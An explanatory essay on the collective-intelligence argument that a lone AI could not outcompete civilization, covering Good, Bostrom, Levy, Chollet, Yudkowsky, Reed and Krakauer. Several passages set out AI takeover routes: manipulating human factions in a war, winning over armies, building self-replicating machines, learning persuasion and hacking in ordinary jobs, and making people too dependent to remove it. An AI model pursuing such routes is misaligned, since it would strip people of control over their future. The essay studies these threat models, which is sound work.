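# Could one AI outcompete civilization? Arguments from collective and cultural intelligence

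## The argument and what it is meant to refute

The collective-intelligence argument concludes that an artificial intelligence (AI) cleverer than any human being could not outcompete human civilization by itself, because people owe most of their power to their societies, tools and accumulated knowledge and only a small part to their individual brains. Philosophers, complexity scientists and social scientists have made versions of this argument since 2016. They are arguing against an older picture in which one machine passes human ability, improves itself and ends up in control of the future.

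Some people fear that a single AI system could outcompete civilization if it reasoned faster and better than the best human specialist in every subject. Such a system would beat any one person at reasoning, and they expect a large enough advantage of this kind to let it beat all eight billion people together. Defenders of the collective-intelligence argument doubt this, because people also have laboratories, armies, markets and libraries, and no one person's intelligence produced the laboratories or the markets.

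### The lone-AI view

The classic version of the older picture comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He called a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdid even the cleverest man at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is one kind of intellectual work, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than itself, and that machine could design a better one again. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the passage, including its best-known line, that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Good added that the machine had to be docile enough to explain how people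 could keep it under control. He did not mean the paper as a warning, though, and its abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time. A machine could outdo every individual chip designer and still fall short of the chip industry, with its suppliers, test equipment and decades of recorded failures. The collective-intelligence argument starts from this possibility, which Good's definition does not rule out.

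Good described how machine ability might grow, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how that ability might turn into control. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a "singleton" as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. He thought a singleton was a plausible outcome if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI, because it could then stop others from catching up. He later called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as a strategic position strong enough for complete world domination. The entry adds that the strength required depends on the state of the rest of the world, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer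 everyone in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared humankind's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. Humankind would be in the same position relative to a superintelligence, meaning an AI or group of AIs that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, the comparison rests on Bostrom's view that people became dominant because they have a slightly larger set of mental abilities than other animals. The notes also report an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

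Some readers of the book tried to estimate how large a lead one project would need. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of the chapter on decisive advantage, a participant questioned the estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The participant thought this was too demanding, because the team might need to overpower only a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies, or might steal wealth faster than others could create it. Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate the assets of a hugely productive firm than to let it plunder theirs. He allowed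 one route to a sudden lead. If the resources that matter changed quickly, a company holding 0.01 percent of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90 percent. These are rough figures from a forum, and nobody derived them carefully. But in this dispute, a lead over every other laboratory matters little unless it is also a lead over everyone else combined.

### Terms

*Individual intelligence* is the ability of one mind, or one running AI system, to solve problems without help from tools or other people. Someone doing long division in her head is using only individual intelligence. *Collective intelligence* is the problem-solving ability of a group, including what the group gains from how its members interact. Two friends planning a trip show a little of it when one remembers the rail strike and the other notices that the hotel dates are wrong.

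*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and technique that each generation inherits, improves and passes on, until no one person could have invented it all. Bread, for example, requires domesticated grain, milling, leavening and an oven, and no one baker invented all of them. An *artifact* is anything made that stores knowledge or performs part of a reasoning task. A street map records a surveyor's work, so a walker can skip most of the reasoning about which way to turn. An *institution* is a lasting arrangement of roles and rules, such as a court, a market, a firm or a state. A court goes on hearing cases after its judge retires because another judge can fill the post.

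Finally, a *lone AI* is a single AI system acting for itself, without the cooperation of other AI systems or human institutions. Much of the argument depends on this definition, which is narrower than the phrase suggests.

### The four steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Human power over the world comes mostly from culture, institutions and artifacts, not from individual brains.
2. An AI's power would depend on the same things.
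3. One AI could neither seize those things nor rebuild them by itself.
4. So a lone AI could not outcompete civilization.

Step 1 is a claim about human beings that we can test against history. Step 2 applies the claim to AI, which may not work the way human minds do. Step 3 is meant to rule out two ways around the argument. An AI without factories, power stations and soldiers might take over existing ones, but then the people who run them would have to obey it or become unnecessary. Or it might build its own, but then it would have to repeat, quickly and without help, work that took a great many people many generations.

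The conclusion follows from the first three steps, but only for an AI that is strictly alone. In the discussion that KatjaGrace hosted, Daniel Kokotajlo commented that an AI takeover (AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against the will of most people) need not look like robots fighting humans. It might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI manipulating events or advising one side, and in charge when the fighting stopped. Step 4 does not cover such an AI, because armies and governments work for it, whether or not they understand what they are doing. A critic could fairly complain that the definition of "lone" makes the conclusion too easy to reach. The best defense is that Kokotajlo's scenario supports the main point, since the AI gets its power through human institutions and would have none without them. That is right about the source of the power, but people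 would still be living under the AI's control.

### Who has made the argument

The main published versions appeared over ten years.

- The philosopher Neil Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, argued that machines with great intelligence but no culture of their own would be unlikely to outcompete people intellectually.
- David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a center for the study of complex systems, wrote in Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016) that artificial aids to thought are centuries old and that the thing to fear is an "aggressive App" that weakens human judgment.
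- François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that problem-solving ability resides mostly in civilization.
- Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, classed today's large AI models with writing, markets and bureaucracies instead of with intelligent agents.
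- Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, predicted that the next leap in intelligence will come from societies of people and machines and not from "a single, titanic mind".

Only Levy comes close to setting out all four steps, and he also draws a distinction that separates them from a different and weaker argument. He notes that people use "singularity" for two events. The first is the arrival of machines far more intelligent than humans, which he thinks is reasonable to expect this century. The second is those machines taking control of human fate, which he thinks might come much later. The collective-intelligence argument can accept the first event. It only has to claim that intelligence alone does not give machines power, whereas the weaker argument claims that AI cannot become that intelligent.

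Chollet defended both claims. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a point-by-point rebuttal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of superintelligence, quotes his essay at length. Chollet denied that general intelligence exists and expected bottlenecks to hold back any self-improving system. He also wrote that "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power". A reader unconvinced by his case against clever machines can still accept that sentence, and much of the later debate is clearer if the two claims are kept separate.

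Farrell and colleagues make a different claim. They hold that large models, the systems behind present-day chatbots, are not agents in any serious sense, though they grant that nothing in principle rules out an artificial agent in the future. *AI as Social Technology*, a restatement of their position, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. If this is right, it removes the danger from large models, but it is a weaker argument against AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with limited human direction. James Evans is an author of the 2025 paper, and a year later he and his co-authors described agents that split into copies and hand one another subtasks. The four steps avoid this difficulty because they grant the lone AI agency and any level of intelligence before asking what it could do with them.

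### The stronger claim

People often go beyond step 4 and conclude that an AI catastrophe is unlikely because no lone AI could outcompete civilization. Levy says that people have less to fear from the singularity than many think. Evans and colleagues warn that the picture of one monolithic mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". The inference from step 4 is natural, but it needs premises that the four steps do not include.

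One missing premise concerns how much power it takes to cause a catastrophe. Outcompeting civilization means becoming stronger than it. The EA Forum entry similarly says of strategic advantage that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction. An AI that wrecked the world's food supply and perished in the collapse would not have outcompeted civilization. Levy remarks in a note that machines need not be cleverer than people for human fate to lie in their hands, and asks readers to imagine a toddler in that position.

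The inference also holds only if the dangerous AI is alone. The four steps don't apply to an AI population, meaning many AI agents running at once, or to firms and governments that have come to run on AI. What counts as "one" AI is also disputed. MIRI objects to Chollet's talk of "individual" agents, arguing that a hundred programs that behave from outside like one coherent, goal-directed agency have the same practical consequences as a single program. Bostrom had made a similar point about singletons, which may contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own ends. A democratic world republic would count as a singleton. So a lone machine was only the most vivid case of the view that the argument is meant to refute.

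Those who make the argument are mostly careful about what they conclude from it, and none of them infers that AI is safe because a lone AI would lose. Levy writes that he has given nothing like a decisive argument that the singularity will not occur or will be benign. Farrell and colleagues think large models could have effects as great as those of print, markets or bureaucracy, but they leave the question open. They count the harms of those earlier technologies as well as the benefits. Krakauer expects less dramatic trouble, from navigation and recommendation software that takes over decisions people used to make.

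### Which evidence bears on which step

Step 1 has the most supporting evidence. Historians and anthropologists have documented clever people who failed because they lacked local knowledge, and ordinary people who flourished because they had inherited it. Experiments on human groups can test a narrower part of the step, whether a group's success depends on its members' ability or on how they work together.

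The case for step 2 rests largely on philosophical argument, because nobody has yet observed a superintelligence trying to get its way. Levy concedes that the step does not follow from step 1, since people outcompete birds without learning to fly. The best-known counterexample is the board game Go. MIRI stresses that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, took three days to surpass everything human players had worked out. This shows that one system can do without accumulated human knowledge in at least one domain, but Go has fixed rules and needs no laboratory, so it is unclear how far the result extends to medicine or war. Evans and colleagues also describe language models as built from the accumulated record of human communication, which means that a lone AI of that type would start out with a large part of human culture, though it would still lack factories and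 the people who know how to run them.

Step 3 depends on scale and speed. Mathematical models of how knowledge grows with a population's size and connectedness indicate what one mind might do without a society around it, and how far a society of copies could make up the difference. Conquests in which a few hundred soldiers brought down an empire challenge the step, though how strongly depends on how many local allies those soldiers had. Christiano's arithmetic about billion-dollar teams is also relevant to this step.

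No evidence bears directly on step 4, because whether it holds depends on the other three steps. Its practical importance depends on whether powerful AI systems will in fact be alone. Experiments in which AI agents work in groups are relevant to that question, as are scenarios in which many systems act together or institutions hand their work to machines. Such evidence could make all four steps matter much less without showing that any of them is false.

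## Philosophical arguments from human culture, and the replies to them

Levy argues against what he calls the Martian model of human success, after the novel and film about a man who survives on Mars by reasoning through one problem after another. On this view, people have settled almost every part of the Earth because they are clever. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends a scholarly version of it. He argues that other animals have only domain-specific intelligence, meaning built-in ways of handling problems their ancestors faced repeatedly, such as spotting a predator. People, he argues, also have domain-general intelligence, which lets them work out how to handle new problems. If general intelligence explains human success, then a machine with much more of it should be much more successful than people.

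Levy accepts that people have general intelligence, and he sees no reason why machines should not have it too, since people are themselves physical things. But he denies that general intelligence explains most of what people can do. His evidence includes the well-equipped explorers who died in places where local people lived well. He also points out that *Homo sapiens* emerged roughly 200,000 years ago, and that human command of the world has grown enormously in the last 50,000 years, although human intelligence has probably grown far less. Levy considers the objection that IQ scores have risen since psychologists began measuring them, and replies that a more complex culture probably caused the rise. Even if he is wrong about the cause, a century or so of rising test scores could not explain a change that began 50,000 years ago.

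People also seem to copy more readily than they reason. Levy describes an experiment by Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello in which adults pulled sweets within reach using a rake with its tines down, so many sweets slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees who had watched this turned the rake over and used the flat side, which worked much better, while children tended to copy the adults. Levy infers that copying local habits has usually served people better than working things out for themselves. A hunter can use a good bow, or obey a food taboo that protects him from poisoning, without knowing why it works.

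### Could a clever machine do without culture?

Levy concedes that none of this settles what a machine could do. He argues that people expect a cleverer machine to beat them because they believe the Martian model, and that this model is false. The expectation loses that support but could still be true, so he also asks whether a machine might succeed on intelligence alone because it lacked the human weaknesses that culture makes up for.

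One such weakness is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence in favor of what one already believes. A scientist is a poor judge of her own theory, but her rivals are eager to find its faults, so a scientific community can reach the truth although each member is biased. Engineers might build a machine without this bias that would not need rivals, but Levy doubts that they could remove every such limitation. Almost anything might be relevant to a decision, even one as simple as where to eat, so no mind is fast enough to consider everything, and every mind needs shortcuts. He also suspects that the bias is useful, because people who stubbornly defend rival theories may search more thoroughly than people who reason calmly about all of them. These are good reasons to think that machine minds would have limits, but Levy gives no reason to think that those limits would be nearly as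 tight as human ones.

A second possibility depends on how fast the world changes. The anthropologists Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd hold that copying others is useful when the environment changes neither too slowly nor too quickly. If it hardly changes, solutions can evolve genetically, and if it changes very fast, what worked for one's parents no longer works. Levy worries mainly about the slow case. His concern is that an AI that stopped the world from changing could catch up with human culture by reading all of it in digitized books, and then win through its greater intelligence. He thinks this unlikely, because an AI would already need enormous power to stop the world from changing.

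The fast case seems more worrying. Levy hopes that the internet will let people spread useful innovations quickly enough to keep up, but a machine that could read everything published each day would gain more from the internet than any person. He adds in a note that books may not contain all of a culture. Some philosophers, including Levy, think that knowing how to do something can't always be reduced to knowing facts. An AI might then need a suitable body, and practice with it, before it could acquire the skills of a surgeon or a toolmaker. This would slow down an AI that had only read about factories, but it would not stop one that had robots.

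### What an AI with a culture would want from people

Levy then concedes that AIs could have a culture of their own, since he thinks culture is no more mysterious than intelligence. They might also improve on human culture, for example by adjusting which innovations they copy, or by running simulated cultures to find out which customs work. Each generation of AIs could hand better methods to the next, which he calls a cultural ratchet. Even if their culture were only as good as human culture, their greater intelligence would give them an advantage. He accepts that such AIs might have the power to eliminate or marginalize humanity.

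From here on, Levy's optimism depends on what the AIs would want rather than what they could do. Groups reason better when their members disagree, and without real disagreement they drift toward groupthink or push one another to extremes. AIs might try to simulate a variety of opinions, but Levy thinks it might be more efficient to consult people, who already have different opinions. If so, AIs would have a reason to keep people alive and thriving as fellow inquirers rather than as pets or farm animals, which would not supply useful disagreement. He also expects people to benefit from what the AIs invent, since inventions have often spread between rival groups.

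The weakest part of this claim is how strong a reason it gives AIs to value people. AIs would have other reasons too, and people take up land and energy that an AI could use for something else. Humans value the diversity of wild species, for medicine among other things, and still clear forests. Levy would need to show that human disagreement was worth more to the AIs than whatever they could do with the resources people use, and he does not attempt this.

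This reason would not protect everyone either. He says that AIs would have reason to keep people in good enough conditions to explore questions that interest the AIs. A few thousand scholars might be enough for that, and nothing in the argument protects people who have no interest in those questions. He also says that people will be more useful to AIs if they do not fall too far behind them, so the AIs' reason to protect people would weaken as the AIs pulled ahead, which is when people would need protection most.

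Levy admits in his conclusion that AIs might be able to simulate diversity and gain more from that than from preserving real people. His own account of disagreement makes this seem more likely. He thinks much of the value of human disagreement comes from people's bias toward defending their own views, and a designer who can leave that bias out of a machine can presumably put it into several machines and let them argue. People also differ in experience and values, but Levy doesn't say which of these differences would be hard for an AI to imitate.

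*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives him some support on this point. It argues that even a very intelligent simulator could not work out in advance what people would buy or vote for. Reed draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that markets reveal knowledge that no planner could gather. Reed's version is that some information about people's preferences does not exist until they choose, so nobody can compute it inside a data center. If he is right, real people know, or will come to know, things that simulated people do not. But an AI would have much less use for this information once it had taken control and no longer depended on customers, voters or allies. Reed's argument is therefore a better reason for an AI to study people before a takeover than to keep them afterward.

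### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet came to a similar view of human achievement by thinking about machines. In the passages of his 2017 essay that MIRI quotes, he describes the brain as one piece of a system that also includes the body, other people and culture, and says that civilization, more than the brain, contains human intelligence. He concludes that intelligence always fits a particular situation, and uses this to defend the claims about power and bottlenecks described earlier. In MIRI's reply, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky says he will only check whether Chollet's arguments against an intelligence explosion are valid, without trying to make the whole case for one.

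Chollet's most abstract argument is that general intelligence does not exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across every possible problem. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it irrelevant, because the real world has patterns and most possible worlds do not. He gives the example of predicting a coin that may be biased. A method that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession bases its estimate on the tosses so far, giving heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After a couple of hundred tosses of the 73 percent coin, it does nearly as well as the fixed method, and it also works for coins with other biases. A person is more general still, and would notice if a coin strictly alternated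 between heads and tails, whereas Laplace's rule would keep giving heads a chance of about one half.

This refutes the objection based on the theorem, but not Chollet's more modest point that a mind needs experience of its surroundings before it can do anything useful in them. Yudkowsky accepts that point. He and Chollet disagree about how much experience a mind needs, which a theorem cannot settle.

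Chollet also points to children who grew up without human company and never developed ordinary human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that people who grow up without light don't develop a normal visual system either, yet light doesn't contain the design of that system. Evolution could rely on light because it was always present, and it could rely on the presence of other people in the same way. Yudkowsky is right that such children tell us little about how much of a mind comes from culture. But his reply doesn't answer Levy's point about dates, which compares people who all grew up around others, with similar brains and very different stocks of knowledge.

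### Does intelligence bring power?

Chollet argues that if brains determined what people can achieve, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and take over the world. They do neither, so he expects a superhuman brain in a human body to do little better than a smart person does today. Yudkowsky answers that the most gifted human is a poor guide to what a machine could do, because all human brains have nearly the same design. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favor the combination. So Einstein could not have had a complex ability that his neighbors lacked entirely, and his brain was certainly not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than theirs. Yudkowsky adds that a similar argument about chimpanzees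 would wrongly conclude that humans could not reach the Moon, because even the cleverest chimpanzee does not build rockets.

This is Yudkowsky's most successful reply, because it defeats the inference from gifted people to gifted machines. But it shows only that the evidence from human IQ is too narrow to establish that power does not grow in proportion to intelligence, so Chollet could still be right about that. Yudkowsky's own evidence is the gap between people and other animals, which defenders of the cultural view explain differently. *Limits to Learning*, an online forum essay that draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, claims that individual chimpanzees and human beings differ little or not at all in intelligence. On this account, people pulled ahead because their strong instinct to imitate let them build up knowledge over generations.

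We can't decide between these explanations by comparing humans with chimpanzees, because the two differ in both brains and culture. Chimpanzees don't learn to run laboratories when people show them how, so human brains must at least give us the ability to take part in a culture. But an AI that has learned from human writing already has some of that ability, so defenders of the cultural view can't assume that it would be in the position of a clever chimpanzee.

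The dispute is partly about what "intelligence" means. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, considers the common definition, the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. He says that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, but that people don't have Stalin in mind when they talk about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a broad definition in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a supplement to their book on the danger of superintelligence. They write that charisma comes from processes in the brain as much as engineering skill does, and that by artificial intelligence they mean everything that separates human brains from mouse brains.

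They are right that a superintelligence need not be a socially awkward genius. But Stalin's power also depended on a party, an army and a police force that obeyed him, and these were not part of his intelligence under any definition. A persuasive AI might win over such an organization, but it would then no longer be a lone AI as defined in the first section.

### Culture, tools and bottlenecks

Chollet expects civilization as a whole to build superhuman AI, using books, computers and science that no individual could have produced. But he says the resulting AI will not be able to build a better AI by itself, "no more than any of us can". Yudkowsky objects that the AI could be larger and faster than any of us, specialize in programming, and have its tools inside it instead of reaching them through a keyboard. It could also copy what another machine knows, whereas people have to teach each newborn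 child from the beginning. He also thinks an AI could take in the recorded part of human culture by reading the internet. He says the chess computer Deep Blue already refuted the general principle that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilization has, and that Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of cooperating players by himself.

These replies rebut the claim that a lone AI would have to start from nothing, and Levy concedes that an AI could learn much of human culture from digitized sources. But they don't cover the parts of civilization that can't be downloaded, such as power stations and chip factories. Yudkowsky addresses those separately by imagining an AI that can design proteins to fold into any shape it wants. He suggests that it could build its own biology and then self-replicating machines, after which it would hardly need the human economy.

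He directly disputes step 3, the claim that one AI could neither seize nor rebuild what civilization has, only in this reply. But he assumes the ability in question without explaining how an AI would get it. An AI would also need laboratories to make and test its first proteins, and it would depend on the people who ran them while it used them.

Yudkowsky similarly misses the point when he complains that the word "individual" adds nothing to Chollet's essay (see the first section). Chollet uses the word to contrast a mind with the tools and society around it, and a hundred programs without electricity are no better off than one.

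The remaining disagreement is about bottlenecks. In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, a recorded interview, Chollet accepts that self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but he denies that an explosion follows, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. In the essay he adds that science has made steady progress without speeding up, even though each generation of scientists has better tools than the last. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time, so people must keep finding ways around their bottlenecks. He broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science but blames bad institutions. He still expects bottlenecks to limit progress, and guesses that making AI researchers a thousand times faster might speed up their field only fifty times.

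So Yudkowsky refutes the claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially, but not the claim that bottlenecks cause large losses. World economic growth is also odd evidence for what a lone AI could do, because billions of people got around those bottlenecks by opening mines, breeding crops and founding firms. Their success does not show that one agent could do the same.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who responded to Chollet's essay on his blog, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Chollet that individuals who changed history seldom did so through intelligence alone, citing William James Sidis, a prodigy whose life he calls rather sad. He disagrees about science, which he thinks has been speeding up because scientists use its results to do more science. Physicists use computers, and quantum physics helps engineers build better ones. He grants that simulating a large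 population of average people at high speed would accelerate discovery, but he expects most of the progress to come from better tools, not simulated people.

Barak still thinks that people have a real chance of creating a technology that destroys them, and he sides with those who worry about systems whose behavior nobody can fully predict. He objects to treating such systems as a new species with minds of its own, which he compares to explaining the weather by the moods of gods. It was easier to think of software as a tool in 2017 than it is now, when AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, but the rest of his position does not depend on the comparison. A person can accept step 1 and still expect dangerous technology to arrive quickly, because the tools that hold so much of human intelligence are improving.

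There is now some evidence on whether AI can speed up its own development, but observers disagree about it. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a survey of the debate on the economics blog Noahpinion, describes a study of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR guessed that AI accounted for most, perhaps 80 percent, of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, relying on unpublished data and the company's own measure of AI ability. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress had accelerated but that each further step cost more research money. These findings can both be true. They count against Chollet's claim that progress stays linear, but they support his claim that improving one part of a system raises the demand for the others.

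Chollet has changed his emphasis since 2017, when he denied that general intelligence existed. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026) describes him as trying to build it from first principles. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that making models larger is no longer a promising route to intelligence. He expects progress to come from systems that adapt to new problems, and thinks the industry has confused memorized skills with general intelligence.

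He now defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into knowledge it can apply elsewhere. On this definition intelligence has a ceiling, and improving it is like making a ball rounder, so he finds it meaningless to talk of an AI with an IQ of 10,000. The ceiling applies only to intelligence in this sense, so a machine close to it could still be far faster than any person and remember far more.

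Chollet also designs tests of adaptation. Fast Company's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* described one of them, ARC-AGI-3, as a test that people could master but most AI systems could not when it launched. An AI system that does well on such a test has one of the abilities that Chollet said machines lacked, but its score is not evidence for or against his older claim that intelligence alone does not bring power.

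### Practice, Go and takeover

Yudkowsky's favorite example in the exchange is Go. Human players learn from centuries of recorded matches and from stronger players, and Yudkowsky doubts that even the most talented person could reinvent the game alone and beat a professional. AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a top professional, first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself and overtook human players in three days, appeared less than two years later. It had a simpler design, without the earlier program's hand-built features.

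Yudkowsky notes that humanity had put a great deal of time, talent and written knowledge into Go, and that one program overtook human players without drawing on any of it. He asks why a future system should not overtake human knowledge of reasoning or science in the same way, and he challenges his opponents to say how those fields differ from Go. He points out that human civilization also taught itself, since it had no aliens to learn from.

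*Limits to Learning* replies that the difference is the supply of data. An AI model's performance depends on both its size and the amount of data it is trained on. A Go program can produce as much data as it needs by playing against itself, because the rules determine who won each game. Only the model's size then limits how good it can become. An AI that wanted to take over the world could not practice this way in the real world. It would have no record of earlier AI takeovers to learn from and no simulator accurate enough to rehearse in. The paper concludes that it would have to learn by trial and error, and that people would notice the failures. Extra intelligence would help, but with diminishing returns. The paper asks readers whether they would prefer an IQ of 200 or early access to every research paper of the next fifty years.

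Reed makes much the same argument about the language models of 2026. He says that models become good at what they practice, which is why they are best at programming. The internet holds an enormous amount of code, which is what programmers produce, but for most other work it holds only descriptions and advice. Reed says that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes well about the board game Dominion, but he does not think that training on descriptions and advice would produce a winning player. He compares it to training a chess program on commentary instead of on games.

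He argues that better learning methods would not solve the problem if the relevant data did not exist, and that simulated practice would not solve it either, because an AI confined to a data center could not tell whether it was really improving. He notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. He expects superintelligence to come only after companies have deployed AI throughout the economy.

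This rejoinder answers Yudkowsky's challenge by naming a difference between Go and conquest and explaining why it matters, but it does not show that a takeover is impossible. Yudkowsky had warned that learning can require some experience without requiring a lot, and neither Reed nor *Limits to Learning* measures how much a takeover would require. An AI can also practice much of the necessary skill in ordinary jobs. It can learn to persuade people by working in sales, to find security flaws by working for a software company, and to manage a supply chain by managing one. Coup plotters have usually never carried out a coup before, but some succeed by relying on what they learned as officers and politicians.

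Governments have never had to resist an AI takeover either, and their plans for one would be as untested as the AI's. An AI would only need to predict events better than its opponents do, not perfectly. Reed would reply that people react in ways nobody can compute in advance, and he describes his own carefully prepared board-game strategies failing within minutes of the start. That is a good reason to expect an inexperienced AI to fail on its first attempt, but the players who beat him could not predict the game either.

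The shortage of practice data therefore mainly affects how quickly an AI could take control and how visible its attempts would be. It is strong evidence against an AI leaving a laboratory one day and controlling the world soon afterward. It is much weaker evidence against a takeover by an AI that has worked for years in the institutions it would have to defeat, because the widespread use of AI that Reed thinks necessary for superintelligence would also give AI systems the missing experience. An AI's visible failures would help people only if they recognized what the failures meant and were willing to respond. *Limits to Learning* argues that no single AI could threaten humanity's existence, but that a group of AI agents running part of the economy could, because people would come to depend on the agents and be unable to remove them.

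## What complexity scientists say about where intelligence resides

Complexity scientists study systems with many interacting parts, such as ant colonies, cities and economies. These systems often do things that none of their parts can do. A market can set a price for wheat, for example, although no buyer or seller knows how much wheat the world needs. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute look for intelligence in groups because they expect a group to solve problems that its members could not solve separately. The Copernicus Festival in Kraków, where the institute's president David Krakauer lectured in 2026, summarized his view of complexity science as a combination of collective order, computation and evolution. This focus on groups explains why these researchers doubt that one very clever machine is the main thing to worry about, though it does not show how much human power comes from groups.

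### Tools that teach and tools that replace skill

Krakauer thinks tools hold much of human intelligence. Rockefeller University's *The Material Nature of Human Intelligence* (2026), a summary of one of his lectures, describes human intelligence as a product of both the brain and material culture, with tools letting people draw on collective problem solving. In Jasiński's interview *David Krakauer* (2026), Krakauer gives the example of a map. It records what many people learned in many places and times, and one person can study it until she no longer needs it.

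In his 2016 essay for Nautilus, Krakauer called the abacus a "complementary" artifact, because expert users learn to calculate on an imagined one and keep the skill when someone takes the real one away. He called calculators and satellite navigation "competitive" artifacts, because they help people only while they have them. He compared the users of such tools to Odysseus' sailors, who ate the lotus and stopped wanting to go home. People give up their own judgment willingly, so the loss doesn't require a hostile machine.

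Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, turns the distinction into a mathematical model. Its first quantity is competence, C, which is how well a person would do a task if she lost the tool. Its second is reliance, R, the chance that she hands any given step to the tool. With the letters simplified, competence changes at the rate

g(1 − R)(M − C) − fRC

The first part of the formula is learning, which is faster when she does more of the steps herself and slows as she nears a ceiling, M. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as she hands over more steps. The numbers g and f set the speeds of learning and forgetting. In a second equation, reliance rises when the tool is easily available and her competence has fallen below a threshold. So handing over steps reduces her skill, which gives her more reason to hand over steps.

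Because of this feedback, a person can settle into either of two stable states, skilled or dependent on the tool. With Krakauer's baseline settings, a well-trained person keeps her skill until the tool's availability reaches about 87 percent of its maximum, and then loses nearly all of it. The skill returns only when availability falls to about 38 percent. Someone who never learned the skill becomes dependent once availability passes that lower figure. Two people with the same calculator can therefore end up in different states, depending on whether they learned arithmetic first. Krakauer concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before calculators, and programming before AI agents that write code.

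Krakauer calls the ceiling M the tool's transparency, meaning the share of its workings that a user could rebuild in her own mind. A map is highly transparent, but satellite navigation is not, because it gives directions without showing how it found them. If transparency is low enough, even experts who come to rely on the tool lose their skill. He thinks someone who works through a language model's answer and checks it may learn a method from it, while someone who simply accepts the answer does not. But he also holds that nobody can internalize a large enough model, however openly its workings are shown. Since AI now reaches billions of people, many with little prior skill, he expects competence to collapse.

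The evidence is stronger for parts of this model than for the whole. A review of 53 studies found that people lose skills they stop using, and Krakauer's fit to its results gives cognitive skills a half-life of about 48 days, compared with 106 for physical ones. In a three-year study, people who used satellite navigation more lost more of their spatial memory, though they hadn't started with a worse sense of direction. But no study has measured competence and reliance together. Nor has anyone tested the prediction that a skill is slow to return by making a tool more available until the skill collapsed, then making the tool scarcer. Krakauer calls the evidence for two stable states indirect. Trials of abacus training, his model case of a good tool, found limited benefits for memory in general and no advantage over other teaching methods after a year.

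The calculator is also an awkward example for him. In the interview he says that the HP-35, a 1970s pocket calculator, destroyed the market for slide rules, but that he looked for a change in schoolchildren's arithmetic and found no evidence of one. He explains that people with no interest in arithmetic had never really learned it, while curious people used the calculator to experiment. His model is consistent with this if schools kept teaching arithmetic first, but we would see the same result if calculators mattered less than he thinks.

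Krakauer also applies the model to whole societies. A population can end up with nearly everyone relying on a tool or nearly everyone able to do without it. It can get stuck in the first state even if people would prefer the second, because each person who learns the skill alone has to make the full effort of learning it.

This matters for step 3 of the collective-intelligence argument, the claim that one AI could neither seize nor rebuild what civilization has. That step relies on the people who run power stations and factories being able to refuse to cooperate. If they can no longer do the work without AI, their refusal would matter much less. A civilization that relied mostly on competitive artifacts might have a great deal of collective intelligence, but people could use little of it in a conflict with the AI that ran the artifacts.

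Krakauer goes further and describes how a tool could take control, a change he calls "agentic reversal". He defines the agent as whichever partner chooses the goal and the method. Suppose a person is unsure what to aim for, and her tool is at least as good as she is at remembering and calculating, and better at choosing what to do. The pair would finish soonest if the tool decided and she carried out its decisions. He argues that she could not easily take the role back, because she would first have to learn a model too large for anyone to learn.

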